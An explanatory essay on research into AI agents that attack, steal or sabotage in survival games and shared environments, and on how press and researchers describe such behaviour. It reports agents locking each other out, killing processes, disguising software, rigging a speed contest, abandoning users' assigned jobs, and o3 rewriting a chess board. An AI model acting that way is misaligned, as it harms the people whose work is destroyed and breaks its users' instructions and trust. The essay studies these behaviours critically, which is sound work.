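Masumori and Ikegami describe the attacks as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which they think models absorb from human writing. The rules of the game explain part of what happened. One agent wrote before attacking that taking the other's energy "may be the only way to survive", which is roughly what the rules imply for an agent that wants to live. But the rules don't explain why a model would want to live, why five models turned down a chance to double their lifespan without losing anything, or why the added sentence had an effect when it didn't change what an agent gains or loses by any action.

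Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when told it was playing a game because its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct. Their reasoning is presumably that a player in a game has nothing real to lose. Role-play explains the drop just as well. The original prompt describes a creature that has an age, a parent and sometimes descendants, and that will die when its energy runs out. The model writes what such a creature might think, feel and do, and telling it that it is playing a game gives it a different character to write. Both explanations predict that the framing matters, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

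The wording of the attack option seems to matter less. In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the agents behaved much as before. But all three versions included attacking as an option and apparently kept the request for feelings. A stricter test would describe the same choice without creatures, for example as two counters, one of which can be emptied into the other.

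The poison experiment is a better test of the survival instinct, because a strong drive to stay alive should show up there too. GPT-4o's behavior fits such a drive, since it attacked in most trials and usually refused to cross the poison. But the two Gemini models, which attacked in half their trials, obeyed the order to walk into poison in 11 out of 12. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to die for the treasure but gave away energy it needed to live. All of these models might still have a drive to survive that is outweighed by obedience in one and by concern for others in another. In that case, the drive explains little about which models attack, and what each developer trained its model to do explains more.

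Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive. Their results offer little support for this, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the larger models in their families and neither attacked.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) comes closer to testing what happens when the benefit is removed, although the victims were people outside the game instead of rivals. Four copies of one model had to last 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a power grid, which the prompt described as forbidden because it supplied hospitals and homes. In two of the three versions, each agent started with enough power to survive without taking any.

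Some of the 11 models took from the grid even though they didn't need to for survival, up to 36 times in a single run, so they can't have been acting out of desperation. Greed, meaning collecting more than they needed, is a better explanation than a wish to harm anyone. Other models took from the grid more often when power was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever took from it, even when it was about to run out of power. It also never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's trials, and similar behavior in two different games is better evidence of a disposition than either result alone.

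### Selfish agents that attacked each other

Researchers can also assign a disposition directly in the prompt. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers, with GPT-5-mini running every agent. Two of the eight starting agents cared about everyone, two about those who returned their help, two about their relatives and two only about themselves. The selfish agents' prompt described them as "willing to lie, steal, manipulate, or fight if necessary" to secure resources. In most of the experiments, every agent could see every other agent's type.

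When food was scarce, one selfish agent attacked the other on the second step without provocation. In its reasoning, it called its victim "same type, most dangerous" because the two would compete to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues point out that the prompt contained no instruction for selfish agents to attack each other. The attacker apparently concluded that an agent like itself would never help it.

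The attack didn't benefit the attacker. The attacker kept hitting its victim for several steps, while the victim tried to arrange joint hunts with the others and never hit back. At step 10 an agent from the family-minded group finished off the victim, and at step 15 a coalition killed the attacker. Neither selfish agent left any offspring.

Under Zhou and colleagues' rules, killing a rival was unlikely to be worthwhile. An attacker loses 1 health point per attempt. Between equals, an attack succeeds 60% of the time and takes 6 points from the victim, none of which go to the attacker. Killing a rival with 20 points therefore takes four successful attacks, or six to seven attempts on average, and the attacker could have used that time to gather food. If the survivors split the freed food equally, one death among eight agents raises each share by only a seventh. Robbery would have given the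 attacker some of the victim's health directly.

The attacker also chose a bad target, because the two selfish agents were each other's only likely allies. On the first step, one of the agents that rewarded cooperation had already proposed killing both of them once the others were healthy enough. The attack weakened one of the two before the coalition arrived.

This is a single case, and Zhou and colleagues call killings rare. Selfish agents or their descendants survived to the end in four of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for the agents that cared about everyone. These counts don't show how much the infighting contributed, since the other agents often shunned or attacked selfish agents anyway. Runs in which selfish agents couldn't attack each other would show this.

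The attack is weak evidence about GPT-5-mini, because a few sentences of prompt turned the same model into both the attacker and its most peaceful neighbours. Another model, GPT-5, could identify an agent's assigned type from its behaviour about 89% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat individual agents' behaviour as instruction-following and look for surprises only in the population as a whole.

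### Five towns with the same laws

The largest comparison between models is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran five simulated towns for 15 days each. Every town had the same ten characters, roles, laws and starting resources. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

Agents constantly lose energy and must spend credits to recharge. They earn credits when others vote for their achievements, and they can also receive them as gifts or steal up to 10 at a time. Agents die only when their energy runs out or the town votes to remove them. Punches can't kill, so violence is a poor way to eliminate a competitor, and theft is the closest equivalent to the loot in earlier games.

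The prompt described violence as criminal and theft as illegal, but it also gave agents reasons to break the law. They had a need for "influence", which they could satisfy by punching or intimidating others as well as by writing good articles. The "conflict mediator" role involved creating real stakes, including through "physical confrontations". Arson earned no credits, but the instructions mentioned characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos".

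The table combines these results with the totals in *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's May 2026 post about the study. Crimes in the table are successful punches, thefts and arsons.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Violations per 100 actions | The same model's rate in the mixed town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
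| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | | |

Crime was barely related to survival. No agents died in the most violent town, and the GPT-5-mini agents died within a week because they didn't do enough to keep themselves alive. The Grok town collapsed after about four days.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report one representative run. The numbers varied between runs, but the general pattern did not. Since only the model differed between the first four towns, the range from 0 to 683 crimes is good evidence that the models already had different tendencies.

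Those tendencies are harder to identify, because every counted act was against the law and the totals therefore reflect respect for stated rules as well as aggression. The Claude agents may have been peaceful or merely obedient. They were not especially honest, since their town had the most confirmed cases of deception, 18, nearly all of them agents begging for credits while claiming to have none. A town with the same tools but no laws would show whether the Claude agents still held back.

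Copies of a model also tend to act alike, so a town of ten copies that avoid crime is weaker evidence than ten independent observations, and may be closer to one. In an unrelated test at Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents running on one model independently gave the same name to their copy of a shared project.

### Provocation in the mixed town

In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues list by agent. (The company reported 352 crimes for the town in its post, and Akkil and colleagues don't explain the difference.) The third Gemini agent played the conflict mediator and committed three. Behaviour varied widely even with the same model and a role that encouraged confrontation.

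In the mixed town, the Grok agents broke the law about a tenth as often as in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding majority restrained them, but a habit of hitting back could produce the same drop without any restraint. On the first day in the Grok town, one agent punched another and the victim punched back at once. If each attack provokes another with probability 0.9, one unprovoked punch leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 punches, including the first. If the victim never retaliates, as many of the Grok agents' neighbours in the mixed town might not have, there is only one punch. The number of punches can therefore fall tenfold even if the agents are just as ready to start a fight.

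Retaliation also explains the most widely reported result. The company wrote that Claude agents, peaceful in their own town, "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed one, and suggested that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. Akkil and colleagues report that one of the two Claude agents committed three violations in 4,122 actions and the other committed none. The violations were one act of intimidation and two thefts, all on the tenth day and against Flora, who had burned down that Claude agent's home twice.

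An agent that had picked up a new norm would probably rob bystanders too, but this one stole from the neighbour that had harmed it. Nobody in the all-Claude town had given it a reason to steal. A disposition to leave others alone unless they attack could therefore explain both records. One agent's conduct on one day is weak evidence that something more general was changing, though it can't rule that out.

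The company also says it doesn't present the results "as causal claims about the underlying models". But Akkil and colleagues define their crime measure so that a high count under identical rules reflects the model rather than its environment. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026), the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok agents were fighting within hours, so they can't have needed ample time.

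Akkil and colleagues chose four fast, inexpensive models to keep costs down. They caution that each company's best model might behave differently.

### Interference mistaken for hostility

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a different cause of conflict, in which agents fought because their instructions clashed and they didn't know it. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. The company gave the agents four hours and ran 120 episodes per model. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

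Only one version could be in service at a time, so each agent kept finding that its work had been undone. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own software to protect it. Some of this helped them finish the job, because disabling a rival gave an agent time to work, just as players in Gathering gained time alone with the apples.

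But they had also misread the situation. Each agent mistook the others' interference for an attack, and the countermeasures that followed strengthened the suspicion. This is a version of Schelling's reciprocal fear without any initial hostility. An agent that finds its work destroyed for the third time would easily pass the 18% level of suspicion at which striking first became worthwhile in the earlier example.

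Sometimes the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. They then stopped, removed their hostile software, left apologies and asked a person to decide. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly. Removing the software is stronger evidence than the apologies because it gave up an advantage. An agent that valued harming its rivals for its own sake would have had little reason to remove it, so these episodes suggest that the sabotage was a means to finish the job.

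In other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up. An agent running on Mythos Preview thought about locking the others out but noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It considered that its opponents might be people with legitimate work to do, which the older models seldom did.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent overpowering the others or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce. Every model had the same instructions, and with 120 episodes each, the differences are too large to be chance.

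Newer models were not always gentler. Agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force more quickly. As with the larger networks in Gathering, some of the difference between models is skill. Winning by force takes both willingness and ability, so the agents in an unsettled episode may have been just as willing but less competent.

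Some Mythos 5 agents ended the fighting another way, by holding a contest to see which version ran fastest. In one case, the agent writing in Rust privately looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The others accepted the result and abandoned the jobs their users had given them, putting their own agreement ahead of their instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in 15 days in the simulated towns, but that record did not predict its behaviour on the shared machine. There, it was one of the two worst at ending the conflict among the models Anthropic tested. In the towns, it knew its neighbours by name and the prompt marked violence and theft as crimes. On the shared machine, it had a job to finish and faced unexplained interference, with no list of forbidden acts.

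## Words for learned fighting

In February 2017, the news site ScienceAlert reported on DeepMind's Gathering experiment under the original headline "Google's new AI has learned to become 'highly aggressive' in stressful situations", which OODA Loop preserves. The researchers had used the phrase "highly aggressive" themselves, but in a much narrower sense.

### From a firing rate to a bad temper

Cooperation in a long game is a matter of degree, so Leibo and colleagues classified policies using a measurable quantity they called a policy's "level of aggressiveness". Policies below one cut-off count as cooperative, policies above a second, higher cut-off count as defecting, and the rest count as neither. In Gathering, the quantity is the firing rate, which includes shots that miss.

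Most press stories kept the word and dropped the definition. They also added words of their own.

| Phrase | Who supplied it | What it corresponds to in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Aggressiveness" | Researchers | Shots fired, divided by the time both players were in the game |
| "Highly aggressive" | Researchers | A higher firing rate after training with scarce apples or long removals |
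| "Greed" and "fear" | Researchers | Two inequalities between average rewards, T > R and P > S |
| "Cognitive capacity" | Researchers | The number of units in the network's hidden layers |
| "More intelligent" | Press | The same number of units |
| "Stressful situations" | Press | How long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out |
| "Feels like it's about to lose" | Press | Nothing |

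The last phrase has no counterpart in Gathering, which has no winner or loser. Each player earns reward for its own apples and sees nearby squares of the map but no one's score. "Stressful" hardly applies either. Social psychologists explain human cooperation partly by trust and emotion, and Leibo and colleagues wrote that their agents "do not have internal variables that directly correspond" to such factors.

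The headline also describes one AI that changed, whereas the researchers trained separate agents for each setting of the game and compared them. ScienceAlert wrote that the agents turned on each other once the apples "began to dwindle", and Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* described a pair that was peaceful at the start. Leibo and colleagues invited this reading in the company's own summary, where they wrote that "as the number of apples is reduced, the agents learn" that tagging may be better, which sounds as if the supply shrank for a single pair.

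These networks could not have noticed a decline in any case. Leibo told Bloomberg, in a story TechCentral republished as *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intentions. Such an agent can respond to a nearly empty map, but it can't compare the map with how it looked a minute earlier. It can't hold a grudge either, because nothing in the network records who hit it.

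The claim about intelligence changed in small steps. The paper says that the number of hidden units "may be interpreted as" the agents' cognitive capacity. TechCentral wrote of "more intelligent agents", and New Equipment Digest's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) said that the system seemed more aggressive "the more human its 'brain' was". The default network had 64 hidden units. Larger networks did fire more, probably because aiming is hard to learn, but they also cooperated more in the hunting game Wolfpack. Engadget included the explanation about aiming but still called the agents "more hostile". ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* described Wolfpack without mentioning that larger networks cooperated more there, so their readers learned only of a link between intelligence and aggression.

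The smaller networks fired their beams less often than the larger ones, but random actions during training were enough to guarantee some shots. ScienceAlert was therefore wrong to add that the "less intelligent" versions opted to leave the beams unused.

The researchers share responsibility with journalists for this language. Besides "highly aggressive", they used "selfish agents" and "peacefully coexist", and Leibo told *Wired* that the model showed "some aspects of human-like behaviour". "Greed" and "fear" are standard labels in the study of social dilemmas, but the paper also explains greed as "the temptation to take out a rival", and several outlets quoted that sentence without the inequality it interprets. A later IFLScience article did trace "highly aggressive" back to the paper and pointed out that the study was mainly about cooperation.

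Some sceptics of the headlines made a different mistake by describing the agents as calculating. A Gathering network does not forecast what will follow, so "reflex" is more accurate than "strategy". Loukides (2017), in *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay*, argued that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy, and not out of reflex, fear or fun. Defence in Depth's *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017) similarly described the agents as making "rational" decisions based on individual gain. Both were right not to attribute emotions to the agents.

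### Names that promise too much

AI researchers worried about such words long before Gathering. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed sloppy habits in the field, including some of McDermott's own. One was the "wishful mnemonic", which Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains as naming part of a program after what the programmer would like it to do. A programmer who calls a routine "understand" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling the routine something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

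The same substitution works for the Gathering result. Agents trained with scarce apples have a higher G0034 than agents trained with plentiful ones. The result is still interesting, but nobody would conclude from it that the agents might trap a rival if their beams failed, or mistreat players in another game. The word "aggressiveness" suggests that agents that fire more would also be hostile in other ways, which Leibo and colleagues didn't test.

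In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) argue that "rich" psychological terms such as "agency", "awareness" and "theory of mind" need care when applied to machines, because psychologists still disagree about when they apply even to animals. "Memory", which has a separate technical meaning in computing, and "learning", which is broad enough to cover machines, cause less confusion. Shevlin and Halina fear that using rich terms loosely will confuse scientists in different fields, encourage premature ethical or legal conclusions, and hide whatever is new about the machine.

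"Aggression" is an awkward term because it only sometimes implies intent. Biologists apply it to fighting worms and wasps without any claim about their minds, while Anderson and Bushman define human aggression by the intent to harm. A biologist and a psychologist could therefore interpret "aggressive policies" differently. The word is also what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and judges, so calling an agent aggressive implies some criticism of it.

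Researchers who study animals have faced this problem for longer. In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which says that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, also developed a plainer vocabulary. They use "agonistic behaviour" for the threats, attacks, defence and flight in conflicts between animals of the same species, and they define acts by their visible form, such as a lunge or a bite, so that two observers can count the same things. The Gathering paper used a word of this kind, "tagging". New Equipment Digest later ran the story under a title about why robots kill, although the game had no robots and nobody in it could die.

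*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can go wrong without such discipline. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes human language and recorded impressive moments, such as when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that apes could use language, then documented and counted every exchange with a chimpanzee named Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. In Nim's longest "sentence", which was 16 signs long, he repeatedly asked for an orange.

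Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, see the same errors in research on whether AI systems scheme against their users. One study reported that language models often cheated at chess, but it counted unexpected moves as cheating because they might be meant to confuse the opponent. An unexpected move may just be a bad one. The charge still held for the model o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. The Gathering measure has a milder form of the same weakness, since a shot at a wall counts towards aggressiveness.

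Morgan's canon is a rule for choosing between explanations while the evidence is undecided, and the preferred explanation can still be false. It is also harder to apply to language models, because it isn't obvious which explanation is the lower one. A model that attacks its neighbour in a survival game might be continuing a familiar kind of story, or it might have worked out that the neighbour's energy would double its lifespan. Imitation and calculation might be easy to rank in an animal, but a language model gets both abilities from the same training.

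AI researchers increasingly describe models in human-like terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this with a language model that fills in blanks. They removed words such as "the model" from a sentence and checked whether "he" or "she" was a more likely replacement than "it". Among abstracts about large language models, the share with at least one human-like sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. The method does not measure whether these descriptions are apt.

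Ibrahim and Cheng think describing models in human terms is often useful but narrows the remedies researchers consider. Researchers who call a model's flattery "sycophancy", for instance, may try prompting it to be more independent, as one might advise a person. Similarly, designers of survival games who call agents "aggressive" might try to teach them restraint. The Gathering results suggest the simpler change of shortening the time a removed player stays out.

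### The opposite mistake

Refusing to use mental terms can also be an error. The primatologist Frans de Waal called it "anthropodenial", a blindness to the humanlike traits of other animals. The philosopher Kristin Andrews and her coauthor Brian Huss use "anthropectomy" for wrongly denying such traits. They argue that researchers sometimes treat missing a real trait as a lesser error than seeing one that isn't there, and that statistical testing doesn't require this.

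De Waal's best argument rests on common descent. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to assume similar processes in both than to invent a separate explanation for each. This argument doesn't support the headlines about Gathering, because the networks share no ancestor with anything that gets angry. Language models are a harder case because they learned from human writing, so when they act like people, the resemblance does have a common source, although copying what angry people write is different from inheriting what makes them angry.

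In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a modest use of mental terms for language models. They accept "belief", "desire" and "knowledge" as reasonable defaults that evidence can overturn, but ask for much more caution about conscious experience. They think we can attribute beliefs to a machine, as we do to a dog, without implying that those beliefs are exactly like ours.

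They also question the common argument against machine minds that a model can't have an ability if it fails an easy variant of the task. Models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The same caution applies to dispositions, since a model that attacks in one survival game and not in another may lack an aggressive disposition, or it may have misread the second game's rules.

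The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for beliefs and desires based on a system's behaviour rather than what goes on inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes him as saying that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires, predicts its behaviour well. On this view, saying "the agent wants the apples to itself" is justified if it predicts what the agent does next, including in situations that weren't used to form the description.

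Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players must work out who is secretly killing the others. For each case, they asked 16 questions that depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote against that player.

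Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated it from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the predictions were much worse for weaker models. Saying that a model "believes this player is the werewolf" is therefore useful for describing strong models but not weak ones, and it makes no claim about what any model experiences.

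Nobody appears to have done the same for aggression, but the earlier formula for spite could be adapted. Suppose an agent will give up at most 5 units of reward to take 50 from its rival, which implies a weight s of 0.1 on the rival's losses. If that weight describes the agent, it should give up as much as 3 units to take 30 and as much as 8 to take 80, including with a different weapon and on a different map. If its choices fit these predictions, "spiteful" is a fair summary. If it gives up 5 units in the first test and nothing in the others, the word only relabels that one result.

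For language models, much of the disagreement is about how widely such predictions hold. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who may play a character that kneecaps rivals, though the role doesn't predict how the actor behaves elsewhere. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, also compare an AI assistant to a character in a story, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and further training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms. If they are right, its traits should persist from one situation to the next.

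*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports them. Its experiments trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants picked up traits from the characters they resembled. For example, if helpful, friendly characters in the stories talk about crows in response to some trigger, a helpful, friendly assistant tends to do the same. We could predict this by thinking of the model as a character with a personality, but we would have little reason to expect it to copy the friendly characters rather than the others if we thought of it purely as a text predictor.

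A trait inferred from one setting can still fail to predict behaviour in another. The word "peaceful" accurately described Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the simulated town but poorly predicted its conduct on the shared machine. The evidence so far favours using human terms to guess how the effects of training will spread, but each guess needs testing in the new setting.

Whether the agent feels anything matters much less to its victims. If a program shuts down a colleague's work, the colleague loses the same number of hours whether the program is angry, following a habit or finishing its own job. Under Grzankowski and colleagues' distinction, a system with no experience at all can still have a real and dangerous tendency to harm. The agent's goal does matter for preventing the next incident, because clearer instructions may stop an agent that is only trying to finish its job but would be a weak defence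 against one that seeks the harm itself.

### What to report

To judge a claim about learned fighting, a reader needs to know what the agent did and how often, what the game rewarded, and what happened when the act no longer helped the agent.

A description of an attack should say who chose it. In the main 2019 combat runs of Neural MMO, the game aimed every attack at the agent with the lowest health, so "the agents learned to pick off the weak" would credit them with a decision the designers made. The description should also say whether shots that missed were counted.

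A reported rate should include the number of trials and a comparison. Summerfield and colleagues recommend accompanying any striking anecdote with how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, and including a control condition that could rule out a more mundane explanation. "GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when told it was playing a game" is more informative than "survival instinct", and it shows how few trials there were.

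HuffPost UK wrote of Gathering that "the aggression was rewarded", but the reward was for apples, not for hits.

A test that removes the incentive to eliminate rivals should use the same trained agent, not a new one trained without the incentive. If nobody has run this test, the report should say so. If the agent keeps harming rivals by whatever means it has, though this leaves it worse off, a writer can call it aggressive and explain why.

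ScienceAlert's article said that "when DeepMind feels like it's about to lose, it opts for 'highly aggressive' strategies". A more accurate version is longer, but still readable:

DeepMind trained pairs of small neural networks to collect apples in a game where they could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player. Firing earned no reward, but it let a player collect apples alone. Networks fired more often if they trained where apples grew back slowly or where a removed player stayed out for longer. The company hasn't published how often those networks fire on a map full of apples.
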